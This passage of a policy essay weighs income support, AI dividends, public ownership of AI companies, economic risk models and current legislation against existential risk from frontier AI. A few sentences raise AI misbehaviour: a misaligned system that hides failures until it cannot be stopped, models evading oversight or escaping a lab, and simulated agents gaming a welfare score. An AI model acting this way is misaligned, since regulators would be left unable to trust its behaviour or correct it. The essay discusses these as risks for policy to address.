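A lower price gives the public a share of the gains, so based on this result, a basic income might also make automation seem fairer. But Magistro and colleagues' scenarios included no compensation for displaced workers, and they asked about one factory's decision, not about whether anyone should train more powerful AI. The information also did not change which policies people wanted. All the groups liked retraining best, ahead of a basic income, a job guarantee or a tax on automation.

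The plan to use workers' anger also requires people to blame automation. *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit 2022), a Bocconi University working paper, found that Americans often don't. In its experiment, 2,977 people read an article about a food manufacturer laying off a fifth of its workforce. Some versions of the article gave no reason, while others said machines would take over part of the work.

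People who learned about the machines were no keener on government intervention than the rest, and they were more likely to think the firm was justified. They worried more about American jobs in general but not about their own. Support for helping workers was already high. Both retraining and financial assistance had the support of close to three quarters of those who were given no reason.

Both experiments took place before ChatGPT came out and concerned factories. Anelli's later videos of AI doing people's own work did affect support for an automation tax and AI regulation. People may need to feel personally threatened before they want AI restrained. If so, anger could grow as AI reaches more offices, even if nobody withholds benefits. A direct test of compensation would promise a replacement income to some office workers but not others, then ask both groups whether they would limit frontier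 AI development.

In *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (2024), Broockman, Rhodes and colleagues found that an American trial paying people $1,000 a month had little effect on recipients' political attitudes or on how much they took part in politics. This counts against the idea that a regular payment makes people passive. But the recipients had not lost their jobs to AI, so they had no particular grievance that the money might ease.

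Politicians may not choose basic income as their concession anyway. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of elected officials from American counties, cities and townships, with about 500 respondents in each of 2022 and 2023. 24% thought a basic income would be a beneficial response to AI, while 58% disagreed. Retraining had 76% support, and 72% wanted regulation to make sure that AI systems in use were safe, robust and fair. The share who thought government should regulate AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023.

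These officials don't make national policy, but their answers suggest that retraining is the more likely way to calm workers. Retraining also fits the pattern that Sterri and Skjelbred fear, because it encourages people who have lost their jobs to look for the solution in their own skills. The survey offers less support for the idea that politicians must choose between helping workers and restraining AI, since large majorities favoured both retraining and safety rules.

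### Payments that depend on AI companies

Voters and finance ministers may become less willing to restrain AI if AI companies fund the payments. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) describes one such scheme, which Bores proposed in April while running for Congress. As a New York legislator, he had championed the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. His AI Dividend would pay Americans directly, but only if AI displaced workers on a large scale, so it isn't strictly a basic income.

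In *AI Is Moving Fast*, Bores lists three events that would start the payments: a sustained fall in the share of people working or looking for work, squeezed wages in affected industries, and rapid productivity growth without matching job growth. The money would also fund education, help for workers changing jobs, and public oversight of AI safety.

Bores would raise part of the money by taxing tokens, the units in which companies measure AI use. He would also change the tax code so that it no longer favours investing in AI over hiring people. The federal government would receive warrants in frontier AI companies, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Bores would set that price so high that the warrants paid off only if the companies were "wildly successful at replacing human labor".

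Warrants could give the government a taste for risk. Suppose a share costs $100 today and the government has the right to buy it for $300. The company can follow a cautious plan that is certain to raise the price to $200. It can also follow a risky plan, with a one-in-three chance of raising the price to $600 and a two-in-three chance of making the share worthless. An ordinary shareholder can expect $200 on average from either plan. The government would get nothing from the cautious plan, because nobody pays $300 for a $200 share. From the risky plan, it could expect:

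1/3 × ($600 − $300) = $100

A treasury concerned only with revenue would prefer the risky plan. Bores compares the AI Dividend to fire insurance, and the warrants do serve that purpose, since they would pay out when workers most needed the money. But unlike a homeowner, who doesn't write the fire code, the government regulates the companies whose success would determine its payout.

A token tax has a milder version of this problem. Its revenue rises roughly in proportion to the number of tokens companies sell, so the government loses revenue whenever it restricts AI use. Limiting training wouldn't reduce revenue at first, because a model in training has no customers, but the government would lose the revenue the finished model might have produced. Supporters of the tax can still want restraint. Greg Casar, whose token tax bill was the subject of a New York Times interview reposted by TaxProf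 Blog, also wrote, with Sanders, the bill to ban superintelligence.

### Owning half of the companies

Sanders's plan for a public wealth fund would give Americans votes in AI companies as well as money from them. According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the plan covers companies with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI or advanced robotics. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones and give them to the Treasury. A seven-member commission, including one expert on AI safety, would manage the shares and vote on the public's behalf.

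Sanders puts the value of the fund at $7 trillion. It would pay out 5% a year, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million Americans:

5% × $7 trillion = $350 billion

$350 billion / 340 million = $1,029

The plan would give the public some control over safety and a financial interest in growth. Sen. Bernie Sanders said in his office's announcement that Americans must have "the ability to slow it down". American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, quotes a provision that may help. The fund's representatives on company boards would have to pursue the commission's goals "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company", and shareholders couldn't hold them liable for it.

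However, the commission's goals include financial solvency as well as public safety, and the payments would depend on the value of the shares. Suppose the commission blocked the training of a new model and AI shares fell by a fifth. The fund would be worth $5.6 trillion, and the annual payment would fall to about $820. The cut would come gradually because payouts would be based on the fund's average value, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). But voters would notice a smaller payment more easily than a catastrophe that never happened, and they elect the president who nominates the commissioners.

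Owning exactly half of a company gives an owner more power to block plans than to push them through. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders proposes that the government should also have equal representation on each board. Its directors could block any plan by voting together, but they couldn't pass one that all the other directors opposed. This favours caution if the board must approve training runs in advance, but helps much less if managers can start them without asking the board.

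Owning half of every leading company could do more for safety than any single vote. Gan's labs race mainly to win a prize. An owner with half of each lab would gain about as much whichever one won and would suffer from a catastrophe at any of them, so it would have little reason to want a race. American Action Forum considers this common ownership dangerous because companies with the same owner may stop competing. That is a fair concern for customers, but competition to be first is also part of what makes frontier development risky. The bill forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate how the companies compete, which might prevent it from telling them all to slow down.

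A stake without voting rights would protect the public much less. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) covers a possible deal that became public in July. A 5% stake in a $1 trillion company would be worth $50 billion, and paying out 5% of that each year would give each American about $7. Few voters would defend a company for $7 a year, so the greater danger is what the company might get from the government in return.

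Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors whose idea Sanders adopted, expect such deals to be bad for regulation. Their *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* predicts that voluntary agreements would produce non-voting shares or a cut of revenue, and describes the arrangement as AI companies bribing the president to stall regulation. Tech Policy Press' *Is the age of purely private-sector AI coming to an end?* points out that a small slice of equity may cost a company less than strict regulation or a forced break-up. Zuckerman suspects that a fund may simply protect AI companies from regulation and competition.

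Critics of public ownership in general have a similar worry. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warns that a regulator may hesitate to enforce rules that would lower the value of a company the government has invested in. Fortune (2026) reports that Michael Bloomberg, the founder of a financial media company, expects government stakes to lead to "cronyism". Bearer-Friend and Polcz recount that the government made Anthropic take its Fable model offline in 2026. If the government had owned half of Anthropic, it would have had to weigh the effect of that order on its own investment.

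A share of AI profits may win political support more easily than a basic income. In a June survey by Verasight, reported in TNW's *Most Americans now say the public should own half*, 69% of 1,690 American adults supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. TNW cautions that mentioning trade-offs in the question might have changed the answer. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes Sanders's bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress, but reports support for sharing AI profits in both parties and within the industry.

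### Alaska's oil dividend

Alaska has made payments similar to a basic income since 1982. The state puts part of its oil revenue into an investment fund and pays residents an annual dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. Alaskans strongly support the dividend. In a 2017 survey for the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for cash payments, 64% of respondents preferred state income taxes to ending it.

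In 2016, Alaska Governor Bill Walker cut the state's dividend by about half to help with a budget shortfall. Mike Dunleavy won the next election after promising larger payments. He then vetoed hundreds of millions of dollars in state spending, including money for the University of Alaska, while pushing for a dividend of about $3,000. The AI Dividend could face a similar conflict, because oversight of AI safety would compete with payments to voters for the same money.

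It is less clear that the dividend makes Alaskans want more oil production. The fund invests around the world, so next year's payment depends far more on its investments than on how much oil the state pumps. The state budget has depended more directly on oil. In 2020, about 58% of voters rejected higher taxes on Alaska's largest oil fields, but they may have been thinking of oil jobs as well as public revenue.

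Sanders cites the Alaska and Norway funds as models for his own. But those funds spread their money across many industries, while his would consist of shares in AI companies. If it sold those shares and bought others, Americans would depend less on AI's growth, but they would lose the votes meant to give them control. A "golden share" might avoid this problem by giving the government a veto over certain decisions without a large share of the profits. American Action Forum notes that the Trump administration obtained one in U.S. Steel as a condition of a merger. A golden share in an AI company could let the government block a training run, though it would provide no money for displaced workers.

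### Security and long-term caution

Some advocates of basic income argue that it would reduce existential risk indirectly, because poverty makes people less patient, less trusting and less willing to cooperate with other countries. People who know they can pay next month's bills may be more willing to accept slower progress now in return for safety later. They may also be less tempted by politicians who blame foreigners for their troubles, which would make international limits on AI easier to negotiate.

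Richer people tend to be more patient about money and more favourable to trade, but this may be partly because patience and education help people earn more. Finland's trial of 2017 and 2018 gives somewhat better evidence. The government paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month, with no obligation to look for work. They later reported more trust in other people and in public institutions than unemployed people on ordinary benefits did. However, fewer than a third of the recipients answered the survey, and the more satisfied ones may have been more likely to answer. The American trial found little change in political views, which counts against both this hope and the fear that payments make people passive.

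More trust wouldn't necessarily mean more caution about AI either. It would help a government withdraw a dangerous model, but people might also believe the government too readily if it said a model was safe.

A payment could build support for restraining AI more directly if it were funded by a tax that restrains AI. Many economists favour this approach to climate change, in which a government taxes carbon emissions and returns the money to everyone in equal amounts. Households that use little energy receive more than they pay, so they have a reason to defend the tax. A government could likewise tax the chips that labs use to train frontier models and share the revenue equally, so that voters who cared nothing about superintelligence would still want to keep the tax.

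Canada's experience suggests that returning a tax's revenue to households may not be enough to sustain public support for the tax. From 2019, the federal government returned most of the revenue from its carbon charge to households in the provinces where the charge applied. Many people still disliked paying more for fuel, and the government ended the charge for consumers in 2025. A tax on training chips might be easier to defend, because few voters would pay it directly. But a basic income funded by that tax would shrink if labs trained less, so voters who had come to rely on it might accept the tax and still oppose limits on frontier development.

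## Which policies serve both aims, and how are the two combined today?

Taxing training chips to fund a basic income would be an attempt to reduce both dangers with one policy. Most other tools that governments are considering address one danger much more than the other, and some have side effects that cancel part of the benefit.

| Tool | Effect on economic displacement | Effect on existential risk | Main conflict |
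|---|---|---|---|
| Income support | Replaces lost income but not bargaining power | Small and uncertain: may keep governments stable, or may weaken demands for restraint | If AI profits pay for it, restraint costs the government money |
| Retraining | Helps if the new jobs last | Close to none | The next model may take over the new job too |
| Automation tax | Slows the replacement of workers | Small: labs sell less but can keep training | Misses research inside labs |
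| Subsidies for AI that complements workers | Raises the value of human skills | Uncertain: may draw money away from frontier development, or add to labs' revenue | Helping more developers compete may intensify the race |
| Testing and licensing of frontier models | Small: delays some models, but a licence may reassure employers | Large if the tests work and the government can refuse a licence | The cost favours the largest companies |
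| Pause on frontier training | Moderate: prevents displacement by future models only | Large if other countries join and researchers use the time well | Delays benefits, including medical ones |

The entries on existential risk are judgements, not measurements, and they describe each tool on its own. Some combinations of tools avoid the conflicts. For example, if general taxation pays for income support, the government can refuse a licence without losing its benefits budget.

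Retraining is popular with voters and officials, but it may be the weakest tool if AI keeps improving. A customer service agent might spend a year learning bookkeeping and finish just as a new model becomes able to do the same work. A pause is the only tool in the table that could do much about both dangers. But employers could still install existing models during a pause, and many have barely started doing so, so displacement could continue.

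### AI that makes workers more valuable

The Hamilton Project's *Building pro-worker AI* (2026), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, proposes changing the kind of AI that companies build. It sorts technologies into five groups: those that make workers better at tasks they already do, those that make machines better at tasks they already do, those that move tasks from people to machines (automation), those that let people do work that used to require a different profession's training, and those that create new tasks for people.

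Creating new tasks reliably makes human skills more valuable, automation reliably does not, and the other three can go either way. For example, software that helps a nurse interpret heart scans makes the nurse more valuable but may make the cardiologist less so.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson think companies neglect worker-friendly AI because they expect to earn more from automation. They also blame the industry's focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as machines that exceed all human capabilities. Their nine recommendations include research grants, prize competitions, stronger antitrust enforcement, and a say for workers in how firms use AI. They would also bring taxes on hiring and training people closer to taxes on equipment and software. If a government taxes wages at 25% and software at 5%, a firm saves money by buying software that costs up to 19% more than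 the worker it replaces:

1.25 / 1.05 = 1.19

These policies would slow frontier development if they drew researchers and money away from AGI. But if a tool for nurses runs on a frontier model, a hospital that buys the tool with a subsidy is also paying the lab. A government could limit this by subsidising only tools that run on models it has already tested. That would give labs a reason to submit to testing, though they could still use the revenue to train something more dangerous.

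### Where the tools conflict

Safety rules can leave an industry with fewer, larger firms, because an audit costs a small company a larger share of its revenue. If a full set of tests cost $20 million a year, it would take 4% of revenue at a company with $500 million in sales, but 0.04% at one with $50 billion.

Legislators can exempt smaller companies, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's AI might be. Safe Superintelligence, a lab co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without selling a product. A threshold based on the computing power used in training would be more likely than a revenue threshold to cover such a lab.

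Having fewer labs helps safety in some ways, because inspectors have fewer places to visit and a company with no close rival has less reason to hurry. But a dominant company has more influence over its regulator and more power over everyone else. The Hamilton Project's call for more competition therefore conflicts with some safety policies. Governments can reduce this conflict by encouraging competition to build useful products while restricting competition to train the most capable model.

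Taxes on deployment have the opposite gap. A lab taxed on every token it sold would owe nothing on a model it used only for its own research, unless the tax also covered internal use. Anthropic expects more of the catastrophic risk to come from internal use. Sterri and Skjelbred warned that restricting only deployment could also bring employers several generations of improvement at once when the restrictions ended. Slowing deployment serves both aims better when the government also controls training.

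Spending on the government's own expertise creates fewer conflicts. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want federal and state governments to hire people who understand AI to help set goals for its use. Someone who knows what an AI agent can do can help forecast job losses and judge whether a lab's safety claims are plausible. Such people are scarce, however, so a government that hires them still has to decide which problem they work on.

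### How much risk is growth worth?

A pause or a strict licensing system would delay economic growth as well as danger. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should run an AI system that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. In his simplest model, each year of running the AI raises consumption by a rate g and carries a probability δ of extinction. Society should keep going until:

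v(c*) = g / δ

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, and c* is the level of consumption at which society should stop running the AI. An average American consumes about $40,000 a year. Economists estimate that a year of life is worth about $250,000, based on what people will pay to avoid fatal risks, so v is about 6 today. If AI produces 10% annual growth with a 1% annual risk of extinction, g/δ is 10. That is more than 6, so society should run the AI.

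But v rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and they have a better life to lose. Once v reaches 10, society should stop. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
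| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is only 5, and society should never start, for any γ in the table. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off. They show that a fairly small disagreement about danger can change the best policy from decades of rapid growth to none.

In a second model, society faces the whole risk once, when it adopts the AI. With γ at 2 and growth rising from 2% to 10% a year, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise that limit only to 7.1%, because consumption can make people better off only up to a point. Christiano's estimate of about a 10% chance of an AI takeover within a year would exceed both limits if a takeover killed everyone.

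Better medicine raises the acceptable risk much more than money does. If AI also halved the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk of extinction would rise from 4.9% to 29%. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units", since both are about whether people stay alive. But his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would disagree, as he acknowledges, and would accept less risk.

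The choice also changes if waiting makes AI safer. A society that could accept a risk of at most 4.9% should refuse a system with a 10% risk, but if five years of research would cut that risk to 3%, it should wait and then adopt the system. Jones leaves both this option and spending on safety out of the calculations.

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that people would pay about $100,000 each to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year of GDP per person. Spread over twenty years, that is about 5% of GDP a year, if the money could remove the risk. Most of the paper's scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even with no weight on future generations. For the United States, 1% is about $300 billion a year, or 1,500 times the cost of the testing institute with 500 specialists described earlier. It is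 unclear whether there are enough useful safety projects to absorb that much money. If there are, safety and income support would compete for the same budget on a much larger scale than they do now.

### Who gets the growth?

Jones's model gives everyone the same growth rate, but economic displacement means that some people gain much less than others. His formula can show how this affects the risk that each person should accept. Someone with average consumption values a year of life at 6 years of consumption, so a 1% annual risk is worth taking only if their own consumption grows by more than 6% a year:

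6 × 1% = 6%

Even if they believe the same facts about the danger, an investor whose income grows by 15% a year should want to run the AI, while a worker whose income grows by 2% should want to stop it. A worker who loses income has no reason to accept any additional risk.

Suppose the government then introduces a basic income that raises the worker's gain from 2% to 7%. The worker should now support running the AI, even though the chance of extinction has not changed. A payment that compensates people for lost jobs could therefore also buy their consent to a risk of death, weakening support for restraint even if they all understood the danger perfectly.

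Low gains make people less willing to accept the risk, but poverty should make them more willing, because, as Jones points out, poor people have more to gain from extra consumption. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the average amount has a v of 2.5 and should accept the 1% risk for growth of 2.5% a year, while someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and should demand 13%. If everyone shared equally in the growth, the rich would therefore be more cautious than the poor. Concentrated gains can reverse this, because owners of AI companies may expect growth well above 13%, while a worker without a job may expect none.

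Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, examines how unequal gains affect support for AI. Chen, who works at the US Federal Reserve Board, wrote a specification and had AI agents write the paper itself. In its main example, a breakthrough raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share, leaving the household with 75% of what it had:

1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

A household can't fully insure itself against losses from AI by buying shares, because founders and private investors own much of the industry. It may therefore prefer to block AI even when the likely gains to society exceed the losses. Government transfers could share those gains and remove this reason for opposition.

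Chen warns in the preface that the proposition about blocking AI is wrong as written and holds only if there is no risk of extinction. With that correction, the argument supports compensating people for displacement but not using compensation to win approval for a technology that might kill them.

### Adopting a dangerous technology slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast the economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may prove to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a "disaster", and some sectors would then be unable to switch back. For instance, a school system that had come to depend on chatbots might be stuck with them even after learning that they harmed students.

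A sector should switch only when:

extra output this year > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck

Here μ is the currently believed probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the annual rate at which it would arrive if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The loss includes all future damage and the old technology's lost output. In the paper's example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is 50%, so their product is 0.5% a year.

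Waiting helps because each year without a disaster is weak evidence that none is coming. Under these assumptions, the estimated probability that a disaster is coming falls from 20% to about 8% after twenty years and 3% after forty. The new technology also keeps improving, so the gain from switching grows. Sectors should switch in order of danger, starting with the least dangerous. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%.

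If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Adoption should be slow because a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong, and society loses little by waiting for benefits that will be enormous later.

Firms switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. For example, suppose a disaster in a sector would cause yearly damage worth four times the sector's output, and the firm would bear half of that damage. With the slower-improving technology, the best time for society to switch this sector under the formula is after about 40 years, but the firm switches after about 29.

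The government can correct for the damage that a firm ignores by taxing use of the technology at the expected amount of that damage. A single economy-wide tax rate can't always make sectors adopt the technology in the right order, because the most dangerous use may be very profitable and cost the adopting firm little. Acemoglu and Lensman also suggest a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-damage sectors can adopt the technology freely while the others wait until a set date.

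Their list of possible harms includes mass unemployment as well as disinformation and cyberattacks. Slower adoption could therefore both protect workers and limit the damage from misuse. It would affect frontier development much less. In the model, the technology improves at the same speed however few sectors use it, and slow adoption doesn't make a disaster less likely. A system that escaped from a lab could also harm sectors that had never adopted it.

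Treating a lack of incidents as evidence of safety is also risky for AI that may hide its failures. If a misaligned system behaves well until it can't be stopped, twenty years without an incident should reassure us much less than the formula implies. Society would need evidence from tests designed to expose such behaviour, so the problem again falls to the regulators of frontier models.

### How the work is divided now

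Most existing rules on AI concern how a particular model or product behaves. *The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026) surveyed 32 laws, standards and company policies and found none with an enforceable numerical limit on the total harm AI does to the economy, including through job losses. Displacement is hard to regulate one product at a time because many firms can together eliminate a profession even if each of them follows every rule.

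Kandasamy proposes a score for an economy's welfare, which governments could use as a limit. But in the paper's simulations, some AI agents learned to score well by combining heavy automation with little redistribution, so Kandasamy concludes that governments would need a separate minimum for redistribution. Regulators dealing with displacement would therefore have to worry about gamed scores, as testers of AI models already do.

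The European Union mostly separates the two dangers. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. It names four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models should assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Job loss is not one of the four, though developers should also look for other risks to society as a whole, which could include mass unemployment. The AI Act does treat hiring software as high-risk, but as Kandasamy points out, that concerns whether the software is fair to applicants. It does not prevent the jobs themselves from disappearing.

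In the United States, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, tried to address both subjects in one law. Their 269-page draft, released on 4 June 2026, dealt mainly with model safety and effects on workers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used inside the company might evade oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

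The draft bill covers both economic displacement and catastrophic risk, but the same rules don't necessarily apply to both. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. Lost wages are not property damage, so a model could put a million people out of work without meeting this definition.

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone safety bill drawn from the broader joint draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reports that the bill would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size. The rules on frontier models, which safety advocates had feared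 a joint bill would lose, instead went forward on their own within seven weeks. The danger for workers is that legislators may never return to the rest of the draft.

Senators have concentrated on catastrophe from the start. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reports that senators were considering new powers for the commerce secretary. This design would separate catastrophic risk from economic displacement and assign catastrophic risk to the Commerce Department, which doesn't run unemployment insurance.

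A general duty to prevent harm can also discourage useful work. Gans (2024) cites research finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. Limiting the duty to the most advanced models would reduce this side effect. The law is also meant to discourage some development of products that might be catastrophic.

The senators disagreed over who should test the models. On 16 September, a coalition asked them for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, in a letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition requested nothing on jobs, although one signatory was Economic Security Project Action, whose sister organisation campaigns for cash payments. Safety groups had signed a letter about workers' rights that spring, so groups on each side have supported the other's cause.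 But on 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

Britain handles the two problems through separate institutions but may be adding shared oversight. Its AI Security Institute, part of the science and technology department, tests advanced models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The Department for Work and Pensions pays unemployment benefits. In November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Andy Burnham would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. A Cabinet committee could compare both departments' plans if Burnham puts jobs on its agenda as well as human control of AI.

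Anthropic has published separate proposals for testing frontier models and for responding to job displacement. The company's summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calls them "two sides of the same challenge". An essay of the same title by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that governments should regulate frontier models like aircraft. Developers would have to pass technical tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse a release. The essay also discusses taxes and the wider economy.

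The economic proposal becomes more ambitious as unemployment rises. At about 5%, Anthropic recommends training grants and wage insurance, which typically covers part of the lost pay when someone takes a lower-paid job. At 10%, it would expand unemployment insurance and have policymakers consider the pace at which firms introduce AI. At unprecedented levels, it would consider a basic income or public investment funds. Unemployment alone would be a poor trigger, since AI can reduce hiring of young people while total employment grows. Anthropic accepts that governments should also watch wages and labour market participation.

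One of Anthropic's proposals could affect both dangers. It would let certain publicly supported savings accounts hold stakes in AI companies, which would spread the gains but also give more voters a reason to oppose limits on those companies. Anthropic is also spending $200 million on research into economic policy. The research could answer useful questions, but a company whose products may displace workers shouldn't be the only one funding research on how governments should respond.

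The DeepMind Institute's evaluation of eleven economic policies also focuses on the economic problem. Such a comparison would be a good place to estimate how each policy affects frontier AI development, because the people designing benefits may not think to consider that effect.

### Separate agencies, one law or shared oversight

Separate agencies are the easiest to hold to account. If benefits arrive late, the public can blame the welfare ministry, and if testers miss a dangerous ability, it can blame the AI regulator. Each agency can also hire the specialists it needs. But neither has to look for side effects. A regulator could approve a safe and very reliable model that then replaces half of a country's accountants, and the employment ministry might not learn of the job losses until the accountants claim benefits. A duty to share forecasts would help, but an agency could still ignore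 the forecasts it receives.

A single law covering both problems lets legislators consider side effects before they vote. They could see, for example, that a tax meant to fund benefits would also make the government dependent on AI profits. But they check for side effects only once unless they keep revising the law, and AI changes much faster than most laws. Accountability also suffers if voters can't tell which half of a long bill their representative supported.

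A single agency responsible for both dangers could notice side effects day to day. But it would need experts on neural networks and experts on child benefit, and its head could point to success on one problem to excuse failure on the other. In a recession, it would face strong pressure to approve a profitable model and use the tax revenue to help the unemployed. People outside the agency might not know it had made this trade-off.

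Shared oversight keeps the specialist agencies and adds a body that can change their plans. Britain has used this design for finance since 2013. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, whose members include the heads of the main regulators, looks for dangers to the whole financial system and can direct those regulators to act in certain areas. A similar committee for AI could bring together the finance and employment ministries and the AI regulator. If the finance minister proposed to use revenue from AI profits to fund benefits, the committee could ask how much of that revenue the government would lose by refusing a licence.

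Such a committee can make it unclear who is responsible, because each agency can say it was waiting for the others to agree. Its members may also spend every meeting on layoffs, which are easier to see than a possible loss of control. The law would therefore have to make one agency responsible for each danger and require the committee to publish its reasons when it overrules either. The two agencies also need different powers to act alone. The welfare ministry can usually wait a month for the committee's decision on new benefits, as long as existing payments continue. The AI regulator should be able to stop a dangerous training run the same day and explain why to the committee afterwards.
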